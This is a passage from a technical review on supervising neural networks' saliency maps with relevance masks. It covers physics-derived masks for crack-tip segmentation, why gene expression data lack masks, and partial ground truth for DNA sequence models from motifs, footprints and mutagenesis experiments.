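A loss on the map can't separate the tint from the clothing either, because a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. Suppose a network classifies clothing by the average redness of its pixels. All its saliency is on the clothing, so the map is perfect and Invariance is zero, even though the network relies entirely on the tint shortcut.

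The experiments have other limits. The shortcuts were artificial, training used only one attribution method, and the researchers did not tune the weights of the combined objective together. They repeated the tests on a different type of network, a pretrained transformer, and reached the same overall conclusions about accuracy and plausibility. Fidelity improved more often with the transformer, but the ranking of the objectives was not consistent.

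### Masks calculated from physics

Saliency maps may be a better training target when the relevance mask comes from knowledge of what produces the data. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a sheet of aluminium alloy. The input is a map of how far each point on the surface has moved under load. The output is a mask of the crack tip, so the task is segmentation, but the training objective has the same form as for a classifier.

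Networks trained only on labels tended to highlight the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. Physics offers a better target. Near a crack tip, the stress at distance r and angle θ follows a formula called the Williams series:

stress = Σ_n r^(n/2 − 1) · (A_n f_n(θ) + B_n g_n(θ))

The functions f_n and g_n are known, and a program fits the numbers A_n and B_n to the measured movements. The first term grows as 1/√r towards the tip, so stress is highest there. Talies and colleagues computed two targets from this field, so no one had to draw them. The binary target marked every point above a stress threshold, while the gradual target also faded as the stress fell.

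They also tried two misleading targets, which directed the maps to corners of the image. For each target they trained ten networks, starting with 30 rounds on labels alone:

| Target for the map | Error in finding the tip | Single patch on distant data | Deletion score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Binary stress field | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Gradual stress field | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47, 0.31 |
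| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52, 0.55 |

The deletion score measures how well the network still performs as the most salient points are removed, so a lower score means a more faithful map. Training towards the stress field made the maps more faithful, while training towards the corners made them less so. The networks with misleading targets found the tip about as well as those with no target, so their maps changed more than their use of the data, as in Heo and colleagues' experiments. Training towards the stress field seems to have changed the networks along with their maps.

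The evidence for better generalisation is mixed. The distant data came from another experiment with a different geometry and load, and had no labels. Talies and colleagues therefore counted how often the network marked exactly one connected patch, whether or not it was in the right place. The binary target improved this figure, but the gradual one gave the worst result of all, with large differences between runs. The paper's claim that physically guided networks were markedly more robust holds only for the binary target.

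The smaller error in finding the tip could also have a simpler cause, which is that the stress field is centred on the crack tip, so the target repeats the label over a wider area. Training with a plain blurred spot at the tip as the target would test whether the physics adds anything. The errors come from the same validation data that the researchers used to choose the best round of each run, so they are all probably too low, though the comparison between targets is fairer.

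Talies and colleagues expect few other tasks to be as suitable. Their method needs a theory that can be turned into a map for each example without manual annotation, and they note that such theories are rare.

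## Why gene expression and microarray data have no masks

Talies and colleagues could calculate masks because physics predicts the stress around a crack. No such formula identifies the genes that determine whether a tumour will spread. Cancela and colleagues gave microarrays as their example of data without masks but did not explain why the masks are missing. There are several reasons, and some would remain even with unlimited time and money for annotation.

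### What a microarray measures

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how active the gene is. A DNA microarray is a small plate with thousands of spots, each carrying pieces of DNA that match one gene. A laboratory labels the RNA from a sample with fluorescent dye and washes it over the plate. The RNA sticks to the matching spots, and a scanner measures how brightly each spot glows. This produces a gene expression profile with one number for each gene.

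The best-known example is a 2002 study of breast tumours by van 't Veer and colleagues, whose table had 24,481 genes and 117 samples. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) reanalysed 96 of the patients. The cancer had spread to other organs within five years in 45 of them and had not in the other 51. They kept only the 5,852 genes whose activity clearly varied, or about 61 genes per patient.

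Larger collections have the same shape. *Discovering and interpreting transcriptomic drivers of imaging traits using neural networks* (Smedley, El-Saden and Hsu, 2019) uses profiles of 12,042 genes from 528 patients with brain tumours. Many laboratories now use RNA sequencing, which reads fragments of RNA and counts how many come from each gene. This also produces one number per gene, so masks are no easier to obtain.

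### Why nobody can mark the genes

A gene is a more meaningful feature than a pixel, because it has a name and often a known function, but its relevance to a particular patient is hard to judge before training. The order of the genes in a profile is arbitrary, and a high value doesn't look like anything. In Smedley and colleagues' study, a neuroradiologist with 26 years of experience recorded six features of brain tumours from MRI scans, such as the amount of swelling. A radiologist could also outline the swelling on a scan, but the networks had to predict these features from gene expression, and no radiologist could look at 12,042 numbers and mark the ones related to swelling.

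Researchers are also usually trying to find out which genes matter. Ioannidis (2005), in *Microarrays and molecular research*, points out that with so many measurements there is usually no strong reason to expect particular genes to matter more than others. If 30 genes out of 30,000 determine the outcome of a cancer, each gene starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. Researchers could rank the genes by their correlation with the outcome and use the top of the list as a mask. This might reduce overfitting, but the mask would contain no independent knowledge of which genes matter, because it would come from the same labels the network trains on.

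The relevant genes may also differ between patients with the same label. Two tumours can both spread, one because of an overactive growth gene and the other because a protective gene has shut down. Breast cancers also fall into types, depending partly on whether they have receptors for the hormone oestrogen. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) reports that classifiers trained and tested only on patients with these receptors had an error rate of 35.9%, compared with 38.7% when both types were included. This may be because different genes matter in the two types, or simply because patients with the receptors are easier to classify.

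Marking each of 20,000 genes separately for 100 patients would take two million judgements. At one second each, the time Bearman and colleagues give for a yes/no label on a photograph, that is 556 hours, or about 14 working weeks. An image has as many pixels as a profile has genes, but one outline labels thousands of pixels at once because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring genes in a profile cannot be grouped this way. The estimate also assumes that someone knows which genes are relevant for each patient.

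### When two genes carry the same information

Suppose genes A and B always have equal values, and a linear model adds them up with weights w_A and w_B. These three models give every patient the same score:

| Weights (w_A, w_B) | Score when A = B = 3 | Saliency map | Score if A falls to 0 and B stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | Only A | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | A and B equally | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | Only B | 6 |

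The prediction loss is identical for all three, so no number of such patients can show which saliency map is right. A mask would determine which weights the model learns. If a negative mask covers B, the explanation loss λw_B² is lowest at (2, 0), so training ends there. If it covers A, training ends at (0, 2). Neither mask reduces accuracy, so testing the model on more patients of the same kind couldn't reveal a wrong mask.

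The choice matters when something affects only one of the genes, such as a drug that blocks A. The three models' predictions then differ completely, as the last column shows. To find out which is right, someone has to change one gene without the other and see what happens, which is rarely possible in patients.

Two genes seldom have exactly equal expression values, but a high correlation causes nearly the same problem. If genes A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the difference between them has a variance of only 0.1. All the evidence about which gene matters is in that difference, and part of the difference is measurement error.

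Even without correlated pairs, having more genes than patients gives a model the kind of freedom that Anders and colleagues described for photographs. Ein-Dor and colleagues' data covers 5,852 genes and 96 patients, so the weights of a linear model can change in at least 5,756 independent directions without altering any of those patients' scores. More data would rule out some of these changes, because most of them would affect predictions for new patients, but it can't separate genes that always vary together.

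### Unstable gene lists

In breast cancer research, for example, van 't Veer and colleagues ranked genes by their correlation with the outcome in 78 patients, built a classifier from the top 70 and tested it on 19 other patients. Such a list of predictive genes is called a signature. Other groups published signatures for the same disease, but the signatures had few genes in common. One group's list of 456 genes shared 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer and colleagues, and only two with a third group's list of 128.

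Ein-Dor and colleagues ruled out differences in patients, arrays and statistical methods as explanations for this by using one dataset and one method. They ranked the 5,852 genes on 77 of the original training patients, divided the ranking into consecutive groups of 70, and built a classifier from each group. Seven other groups, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did.

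With about 83 groups and only 19 test patients, some of these matches could be due to chance. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions into training and test patients. They counted a group only if it made no more errors than the top 70 on both the training patients and the test patients. The comparison on the training patients favours the top 70, because those patients' data determined the ranking. Even so, more than 70% of the divisions produced at least one such group, and the average was about four.

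Several known cancer genes ranked outside the top 70. EZH2, which makes tumours more aggressive, ranked 92nd, and the cancer gene NRAS ranked 260th. A mask made from the top 70 would have marked both as irrelevant.

The lists also change with the choice of patients. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007), in *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, drew 78 of the 97 patients at random 500 times and listed the 50 most predictive genes each time. Kim pooled eight breast cancer datasets with a total of 1,372 patients and compared lists made from random samples of different sizes.

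| Study | Patients in each sample | Genes on each list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ein-Dor and colleagues | 77 of 96 | 70 | Two lists share 33.7 genes on average |
| Ein-Dor and colleagues | 77, drawn with repeats | 70 | Two lists share 12.2 |
| Michiels and colleagues | 78 of 97 | 50 | 564 different genes appear at least once |
| Kim | 100 of 1,372 | 100 | Two lists share 1.3 |
| Kim | 600 of 1,372 | 100 | Two lists share 16.6 |

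Drawing with repeats imitates recruiting new patients, so 12.2 is the better estimate of how many genes the lists from two separate studies would share. Chance alone would give less than one shared gene, so the lists contain real information. Of the 70 genes that van 't Veer and colleagues published, 14 appeared in more than half of Michiels and colleagues' lists.

The ranking is unstable because many genes have similar correlations with the outcome. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes associated with the outcome, allowing for about 10% false positives. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients, each estimate had a typical error of about 0.1. If two genes have true correlations of 0.45 and 0.35, and their errors are independent, they will appear in the wrong order about one time in four. With hundreds of genes this close together, chance partly determines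 which ones rank in the top 70.

*Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed the seven largest studies that had used microarrays to predict cancer outcomes. The gene lists were highly unstable across many random training sets, and in five of the seven studies the classifiers did no better than chance.

The 70-gene signature has done better than that in new patients. According to Michiels and colleagues' 2007 article, when it was tested on 307 patients, it correctly identified 90% of those whose cancer later spread, but only 42% of those whose cancer did not. So a gene list can be useful for prediction without being the only right one.

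### Whether more patients would settle the lists

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany developed a method for calculating how many patients a study needs to produce a stable gene list. Two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half their genes. Kim's results fit their prediction of about 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients. The true overlap is probably lower than Kim measured, because two random samples of 600 from the same 1,372 patients have about 262 patients in common.

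Predictions became stable much sooner. Classifiers trained on different samples of 100 patients agreed on 83.3% of new patients, and those trained on samples of 500 agreed on 96.5%. They were still wrong about a third of the time, so they often made the same mistakes. The labels can therefore largely determine a classifier's predictions without determining which genes it uses, much as in the example of genes A and B.

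Even a stable list of genes would not be a relevance mask. Studying more patients reduces the error in each correlation and so establishes which genes correlate most with the outcome. But a gene can correlate strongly either because it causes the cancer to spread or because it becomes active alongside the genes that do. The ranking doesn't distinguish these cases, and it is the same for every patient.

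### Random genes that predict survival

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed that successful prediction is weak evidence of relevance. They combined the genes in each signature into a single score and checked whether it was associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. Three signatures from unrelated research were all associated with survival: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice.

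They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene lists of the same size. Twenty-eight signatures did not do significantly better than the random lists, and 11 did worse than the median random list. More than 90% of random lists with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

The main reason was proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Venet and colleagues found the 1% of genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA, in 36 kinds of healthy tissue. They used the median activity of those genes in each tumour as an index of proliferation. In the breast cancer data, 58% of all genes were significantly correlated with this index, so any large random list includes many genes that reflect proliferation. When they adjusted the data for the index, the published signatures lost most of their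 association with survival, though a few remained strong predictors.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It also argues that a real signature predicts outcome in a stated direction, such as high activity meaning a poor outcome, and that fewer random lists would match that direction by chance. These objections are reasonable for the three signatures. But Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison of published and random lists on a second group of 380 patients, where at most 31% of the published signatures beat 95% of random lists.

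That is still six times the 5% we would expect if the published signatures were no better than random, so some do contain specific information. Breast cancer may also be an extreme case. For pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports testing more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted the outcome in each of three patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth.

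The breast cancer results mean that checking whether the marked features are enough for a prediction is a very weak test of their relevance. A person can check a mask of a cat by looking at whether the marked pixels show a cat. The equivalent test for a list of genes is whether it predicts survival, and most large random lists would pass.

### When the genes define the label

The relevant genes are known when researchers used them to define the label. Smedley and colleagues trained a network to sort brain tumours into four molecular subtypes, which earlier research had defined by the activity of 840 genes. They then tested the network by setting all but a chosen set of genes to zero. It classified almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) when given only the 840 genes, and much worse when given 200 random genes from outside the list.

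They also ranked all 12,042 genes by how well the network could classify using each one alone. The top 500 included 270 of the subtype genes, compared with about 35 expected by chance. The other 230 were not part of the subtype definition but were still predictive, probably because they vary together with genes that are. A negative mask over everything outside the 840 subtype genes would penalise the network for using them. That might be reasonable for this label, which is itself a summary of gene expression, but no such list of genes exists for whether a patient will survive.

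### What biological knowledge can supply

Some databases list genes that are often mutated in cancer, and others list pathways, which are groups of genes that work together on one process in the cell. This knowledge is global, because it links a gene to a disease or process in general. We can know that NRAS can drive cancer without knowing whether it drove a particular patient's cancer.

Global knowledge can still improve predictions, as Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) showed in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*. They used 3,025 mutations and seven chromosome changes to predict how strongly cells from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would respond to 12 drugs. Two experts received a form listing the chromosome changes and 161 mutations already linked to cancer. For each drug, they could say whether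 a feature was relevant and whether it made the cells more or less sensitive, a direction that an ordinary relevance mask doesn't record.

The model treats each answer as evidence that may be wrong. Before seeing any data, it gives a feature a one in three chance of being relevant to a drug and assumes that experts are right nine times out of ten. If an expert calls the feature relevant, its chance becomes

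(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.82

The patient data can then raise or lower this figure. With the senior expert's answers, the average squared error fell from 0.93 to 0.86, and predictions improved for all 12 drugs. With the answers of the other expert, a doctoral candidate, the error fell only to 0.92. Both experts had seen the data before, so the gain may be slightly too large, although Sundin and colleagues told them to answer from general knowledge.

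This is the best evidence here that people can supply useful relevance judgements for genomic data, but the judgements were not masks for individual patients. Each answer applied to all 51 patients and, according to the experts, to all drugs with the same target. The experts therefore had to make only 672 judgements, one for each of 168 features in each of four drug groups. Separate masks over 3,032 features for 51 patients would have required more than 150,000. Sundin and colleagues also left out gene expression, because its effects on drug response are less well known than those of mutations.

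Curated lists can also shorten the input. *In-silico Prediction of Synergistic Anti-Cancer Drug Combinations Using Multi-omics Data* found that models using 2,121 features chosen for their biological meaning predicted the effects of drug combinations as well as models using all 111,168. This makes the list a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that the other 98% of features are irrelevant, since many of them may repeat the same information.

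The lists are also uneven, because they reflect what researchers have studied. *Integrative Network Analysis of Single-Cell RNA Findings and a Priori Knowledge*, from January 2026, collected 1,412 genes linked to active multiple myeloma from public sources, but found extremely little curated information on the two conditions that can precede the disease. A gene's absence from a list may mean only that nobody has investigated it, so treating unlisted genes as irrelevant would penalise a neural network for discovering something new. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, note that it can be hard to label features as simply relevant or irrelevant, and use networks of related genes in training instead.

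Gene-knockout screens, in which researchers disable one gene at a time in lab-grown cells and record, for example, whether the cells stop growing, come closer to showing causes. Separating genes A and B requires this kind of intervention. However, growth in a dish is a different outcome from cancer spreading in a patient over five years, which also depends on the immune system and treatment. A screen can also miss relevant genes. If B can perform A's function, disabling either one alone may have no effect. And a result for one cell line doesn't provide a mask for each patient.

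### Negative masks

A few negative masks are possible. Microarrays include control spots, which either match no human gene or match RNA that the laboratory adds in known amounts. A classifier should not use them, so a negative mask over them would be correct for every sample. Some test datasets also contain irrelevant features by design. Arcene, one of the datasets that Cancela and colleagues used, has 10,000 features, of which 3,000 are irrelevant. In both cases the same features are irrelevant for every sample, so deleting them is simpler than training with a mask.

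Deleting the control spots would not remove the shortcut they can reveal, because the laboratory processing that partly determines their brightness also affects the spots for real genes. Differences in brightness caused by the laboratory or date of processing are called batch effects. If one hospital supplied most of the patients with poor outcomes, a network could recognise the hospital from small shifts in thousands of genes. A mask can't mark those shifts as irrelevant without marking the genes as irrelevant too.

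Researchers usually correct the data instead. Kim subtracted each gene's average within each of the eight datasets, and the samples then no longer grouped visibly by dataset. This correction can also remove real information. Suppose a gene's activity is one unit higher in patients with poor outcomes, who make up 80% of one dataset and 20% of another. The gene's averages in the two datasets then differ by 0.6 for a biological reason, and the correction removes that difference along with any batch effect.

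Proliferation is a similar problem for anyone who wants a network to find other causes of poor survival. The obvious negative mask would cover the genes known to control cell division. Venet and colleagues tested the equivalent by deleting such genes from a published signature, using three definitions of which genes to remove. The remaining genes were still far more correlated with the proliferation index than genes in general. More than half of all genes carry some of this signal, so a mask wide enough to block it would also hide much of the information a network needs to find anything else.

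## DNA sequence: partial ground truth from motifs and experiments

Unlike a gene expression profile, a DNA sequence has a meaningful order, and its neighbouring letters, called bases, often work together. Someone could therefore mark a stretch of bases as relevant, much as they would outline an object in an image, but it is difficult to know which stretch to mark.

Cells control their genes partly through proteins called transcription factors, which attach to DNA in promoters, where genes start, and in enhancers, which may be far away. Each factor tends to bind a short pattern of bases, its motif. A network might take a few hundred bases and predict whether a certain factor binds there, or how strongly the stretch activates a gene. The input has four features per position, one for each base (A, C, G or T), with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the others. A relevance mask would need one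 value per position.

The labels don't supply those values. Binding experiments usually detect a protein somewhere within a region of hundreds of bases, while its motif may be only six bases long. A biologist can't simply see the motif in the sequence, as a radiologist can see a shadow on an X-ray.

### Planted motifs

Exact masks exist only for synthetic sequences. For example, a program generates random background DNA, inserts a motif at positions 81 to 86, and labels the sequence positive. The mask is 1 at those six positions and 0 elsewhere. *inMOTIFin* (2025), which presents such a program, notes that developers commonly test their tools on simulated sequences because they rarely know the ground truth for real ones. The program can also insert motifs in groups to imitate transcription factors that bind cooperatively.

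Even these masks can be incomplete, because a short motif can also appear in the background by chance. In 500 random bases, with all four bases equally common, a fixed six-base pattern has about an 11% chance of appearing on a given strand. Unless researchers filter these copies out, some negative sequences will contain the motif and some positive ones will contain a second copy that the mask leaves out.

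Simulated sequences are also much simpler than genomes. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, aimed to make simulations more realistic, but no simulation can include a biological rule that nobody has discovered.

### Matches to known motifs

For real sequences, the cheapest source of masks is a scan for known motifs. A program uses a table of how often each base occurs at each position of a factor's known binding sites. It slides this table along the sequence and gives each stretch of bases b₁, b₂, … a score:

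score = Σ_i log₂(p_i(b_i) / q(b_i))

Here p_i(b_i) is the frequency of that base at position i of the known sites, and q(b_i) is its frequency in DNA generally. Stretches that score above a threshold count as matches.

Short motifs match far too often by chance. If all four bases are equally common, a pattern of six fixed bases has a 1 in 4,096 chance of appearing at any given position. It would appear about 1.5 million times in the three billion bases of the human genome, counting both strands. Real motifs often allow more than one base at a position, which produces even more matches.

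Lalanne, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers*, compared motif matches with measured effects in five mouse enhancers. They scanned 300 bases of each enhancer for motifs of transcription factors known to be important in the cell type, and found 20 to 37 matches per enhancer. They changed every base and measured the enhancer's activity. Only 8 to 15 matches per enhancer were functional, meaning that activity fell when a change weakened the match. The strength of a match explained 14% of the variation in how much a site contributed to activity.

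The scan was better at finding bases that mattered than at excluding those that didn't. Of 970 substitutions that clearly lowered activity, 73% weakened a matched site. A positive mask made from matches would therefore resemble the enlarged boxes that Rao and colleagues tested on photographs, covering most of what is relevant and a lot that isn't. Their Energy loss tolerates such masks, but it would still penalise a network for using the bases changed in the other 27% of substitutions. The scan also depended on knowing which factors to look for.

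Researchers can discard many chance motif matches by keeping only those in regions where an experiment detected the transcription factor. UniBind, a public database of binding sites, selects its sites this way. These sites are more credible than motif matches alone, but binding at them may not affect any gene.

### Footprints

Footprinting shows more precisely where proteins bind. The enzyme DNase I cuts DNA wherever it can reach, but a bound protein shields the bases underneath. When researchers sequence the fragments, they see a short gap in the cuts, called the footprint. They don't need to know the motif in advance, and the footprint shows that a protein was bound in real cells.

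A footprint used as a mask has the same weakness as an object outline. It includes every base the protein covers, although the protein may recognise only some of them. The gap can also be misleading, because cutting enzymes prefer some sequences to others. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe this bias in a related method that uses a different enzyme, and say that researchers can correct it only partially.

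Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, checked trained networks by finding the genetic variants that most influenced each network's predictions of gene activity and counting how many lay in footprints. They had to adjust the counts for distance from the gene's start, because footprints are unevenly spread around gene starts and the influential variants lie at different distances in different models. An explanation loss based on footprints would have a similar problem, because a network could lower it by moving saliency to where footprints are common, much as a central spot resembled human marks on aligned faces.

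### Changing every base

Saturation mutagenesis tests relevance directly by changing each base and measuring what happens. Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*, did this for 20 human promoters and enhancers linked to disease and one other enhancer. Their method, a massively parallel reporter assay, had four main steps:

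1. They copied each element with a deliberately error-prone process, which introduced less than one change per 100 bases.
2. They joined each copy to a reporter gene and a random tag of 15 or 20 bases that identified the copy.
3. They put the copies into cultured cells and counted the tags in the cells' RNA and DNA. More RNA for the same amount of DNA meant a more active element.
4. They estimated the effect of each change with a linear regression, since many copies carried several changes.

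The experiment measured 31,243 changes at 9,834 positions. Of these changes, 4,830 (15%) had a statistically significant effect, and most of the effects were small. The median effect was a 24% fall in activity for harmful changes and a 20% rise for the others. Measurements from independently made libraries of the same element correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, so the best of these data are very reliable.

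However, they cover only about 0.0003% of the human genome, in elements 187 to 601 bases long. Kircher and colleagues chose elements that already had a working test in a cell line, and tested only one of them in two cell types. They also tested each element outside its chromosome, without the distant DNA that might normally influence it.

Later work has added detail more than it has widened coverage. Lalanne and colleagues' five enhancers add 1,500 positions, measured in one type of mouse cell. *MPRAVarDB*, a database of reporter experiments, has 242,818 variants from more than 30 cell lines, but most are scattered and were chosen for their association with diseases or traits. For a typical element, such data would fill in only one or two positions of a mask.

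### Turning effects into a mask

Even with complete measurements, someone has to choose a threshold for which bases to mark. In Kircher and colleagues' data, requiring a twofold change in activity instead of statistical significance would reduce the number of marked changes from 4,830 to 642. Lalanne and colleagues used a threshold of 1.25-fold and found that 47% to 73% of positions were sensitive in four of their five enhancers.

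A change without a significant effect isn't necessarily harmless. Kircher and colleagues' copying process produced swaps between A and G or between C and T more often than other substitutions. Of these common swaps, 22% had significant effects, compared with 13% of the rarer substitutions. The rarer ones had larger effects on average but reached significance less often because there were fewer copies to measure. A negative mask based on significance would therefore wrongly include some of them.

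A substitution can also have a large effect at a base that does nothing in the original sequence. Of 210 substitutions that strongly raised activity in Lalanne and colleagues' enhancers, 88 created a binding site where there had been almost none. Marking those positions as relevant would confuse what the sequence does with what it could do after a change. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) separates these effects by giving each position two scores, for the largest loss and the largest gain that any substitution there causes. For most purposes, a relevance mask should use only the loss scores.

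### Testing saliency maps after training

Kelley and colleagues compute their scores with a neural network rather than measuring them in a laboratory. Their method, in silico mutagenesis, makes every possible single-base change in the input and records how the network's prediction changes. The resulting saliency map has the same form as the experimental data, so researchers can compare the two directly.

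Such comparisons are the main use of mutagenesis data, because a few elements are enough to show that a map is wrong but may not be enough to train a network. Nagai and colleagues describe two problems with training. If developers mix these data with ordinary data from the whole genome, a few elements with thousands of measurements each dominate the loss. If they train further on one element alone, predictions may improve for that element but get worse elsewhere. In photographs, Rao and colleagues moved saliency using boxes on only 25 images. No one has tested whether the 26 elements above would do the same for DNA, and Lalanne and colleagues emphasise how much individual elements differ.

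Annotated binding sites allow much larger tests. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three kinds of network to predict binding by five transcription factors and computed saliency maps with five attribution methods. For each sequence with a UniBind site, they took the stretch with the highest total saliency and measured how much of it overlapped the site. The overlaps below are for one of the three networks:

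| Factor | Sequences | With an annotated site | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 103,518 | 42,736 | Median above 0.5 |
| MAX | 119,822 | 31,557 | Median 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | 29,350 | 10,404 | Median 0.2–0.4; near 0 for one method |
| SP1 | 15,752 | 1,808 | Near 0 |
| TBP | 44,042 | 2,313 | Near 0 |

The attribution methods also disagreed with each other. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.37. The two methods that overlapped most shared about 13 of their 20 most important positions. Zhou and colleagues understate this overlap when they say that methods agreed on fewer than half of the most important positions. Their measure divides shared positions by all positions on either list, and its highest value was 0.494.

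The failures on SP1 and TBP may be due more to the networks than to the maps. SP1 binds DNA rich in G and C, and TBP binds DNA rich in A and T, so a network can predict binding from the overall mix of bases without finding the motif. Removing the most salient positions barely changed these predictions, as we would expect if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence. The mix of bases would then be a shortcut, like the colour tint on pictures of clothing. SP1 and TBP also have the smallest shares of annotated sequences, so masks would be scarcest for the networks that most need correction.

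Another kind of test concerns only the network's behaviour. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) used 18,682 mutated sequences in which a network no longer recognised the place where a cell starts translating a gene into protein. The position of each mutation was known, so the study could check whether maps from seven attribution methods peaked there. These positions serve as ground truth for fidelity, even if the mutation's effect in a cell is unknown.

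### How well sequence models match the measurements

The standard test comes from CAGI5, a prediction contest that used Kircher and colleagues' measurements. According to *Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function*, the contest covered about 17,500 single-base changes in 14 regions. Participants received a quarter of the results for training and had to predict the rest.

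AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes a million bases and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along them. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, compared its predicted effects on accessibility (how exposed the DNA is) with the effects measured in CAGI5. Wang, Galvin and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic MPRA perturbation supervision improves variant-effect prediction in sequence-to-function models*, tested a similar model, Borzoi, on the promoters alone:

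| Model | Test | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, accessibility in the matching cell type | All regions | 0.57 |
| AlphaGenome, regression on accessibility in all cell types | All regions | 0.63 |
| AlphaGenome, regression on several kinds of prediction | All regions | 0.65 |
| Borzoi | Promoters | 0.28 |
| Borzoi after training on synthetic effects | Promoters | 0.54 |

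A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in measured effects, and 0.65 for about two fifths. Measurement error can't explain most of the rest, at least for the elements whose independent measurements correlated at 0.96 or more.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers turn a model's output into one number. In *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, Murphy, Durán and Koo (2026) added up predicted accessibility over the central 384 bases instead of the 501 used by Avsec and colleagues, to match the length of DNA in the assay. This raised AlphaGenome's agreement by 25% on the variants they tested. The two models in the table also can't be ranked, since Avsec and colleagues found that an ensemble of Borzoi models did about as well as AlphaGenome's 0.57.

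Correlations like these may overstate a model's value as a source of relevance masks, because they partly measure whether it predicts that a change raises or lowers activity, while an ordinary mask records only how much a feature matters. AlphaGenome often predicted the direction of an effect correctly but not its size. For natural variants that affect accessibility, its correlation was 0.74 with the signs of the effects included and 0.45 without them. For variants that affect binding of the factor SPI1, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.12 when the signs were removed.

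Results are weaker outside the standard test. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* found that, in neurons, variants that AlphaGenome and the older model Enformer scored highly were only modestly more likely to have a measured effect. Both models did much better on highly active elements. According to the study, no single experiment gives complete ground truth, since a reporter assay tests a short fragment outside its normal surroundings.

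### Training on measured effects

No published study appears to have used an explanation loss to fit a DNA network's saliency map to measured effects at every base. AttnGen, which does use saliency in training, learns its own important positions. But training on the effects of variants comes close. If x is a sequence, x′ is the same sequence with one base changed, and Δ is the measured difference in activity, the simplest loss is:

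L = (f(x′) − f(x) − Δ)²

The difference f(x′) − f(x) is one entry in the in silico mutagenesis map, so applying this loss to every possible substitution would train the whole map against the experiment. The loss would also avoid some of the problems of gradient penalties, because it compares the network's outputs for two real sequences.

Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Enformer on people's genomes and gene activity, together with the measured effects of more than 200,000 variants. These variants were scattered, so they constrained only isolated points of each map. Adding them did not improve predictions of how gene activity differs between people, whether or not the genes were used in training.

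Wang and colleagues considered real saturation data too limited, so they generated artificial measurements to train Borzoi. They trained 16 models on 110,359 reporter measurements, combined them into one, and used it to predict the effects of 600 variants for each of 1,000 genes. Training Borzoi on these predictions raised its correlation with measured effects from 0.28 to 0.54 on the CAGI5 promoters, and from 0.39 to 0.46 on 903 natural variants that affect gene activity in blood. Performance on Borzoi's original tasks did not suffer.

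This is the best evidence that supervising effects can make a DNA network's responses more accurate. The supervision came from a model, so Borzoi could have copied that model's mistakes, but the tests used real data. For a fixed total number of variants, using more genes with fewer variants each worked better than using fewer genes with more variants each. That favours broad, incomplete masks over the complete masks for a handful of elements that saturation mutagenesis provides.

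A model trained on one kind of experiment can overfit to it, though. Murphy and colleagues trained all of AlphaGenome's encoder, the part that detects local patterns, on reporter data. The model overfitted to that assay and did worse on CAGI5 than a version in which they kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top.

### How neighbours change the effect of a base

Suppose an element contains two binding sites, A and B, and a single change is enough to break either one. The table shows its activity under three different rules:

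| Rule | Both intact | A broken | B broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites are needed | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either site is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Neither site matters | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

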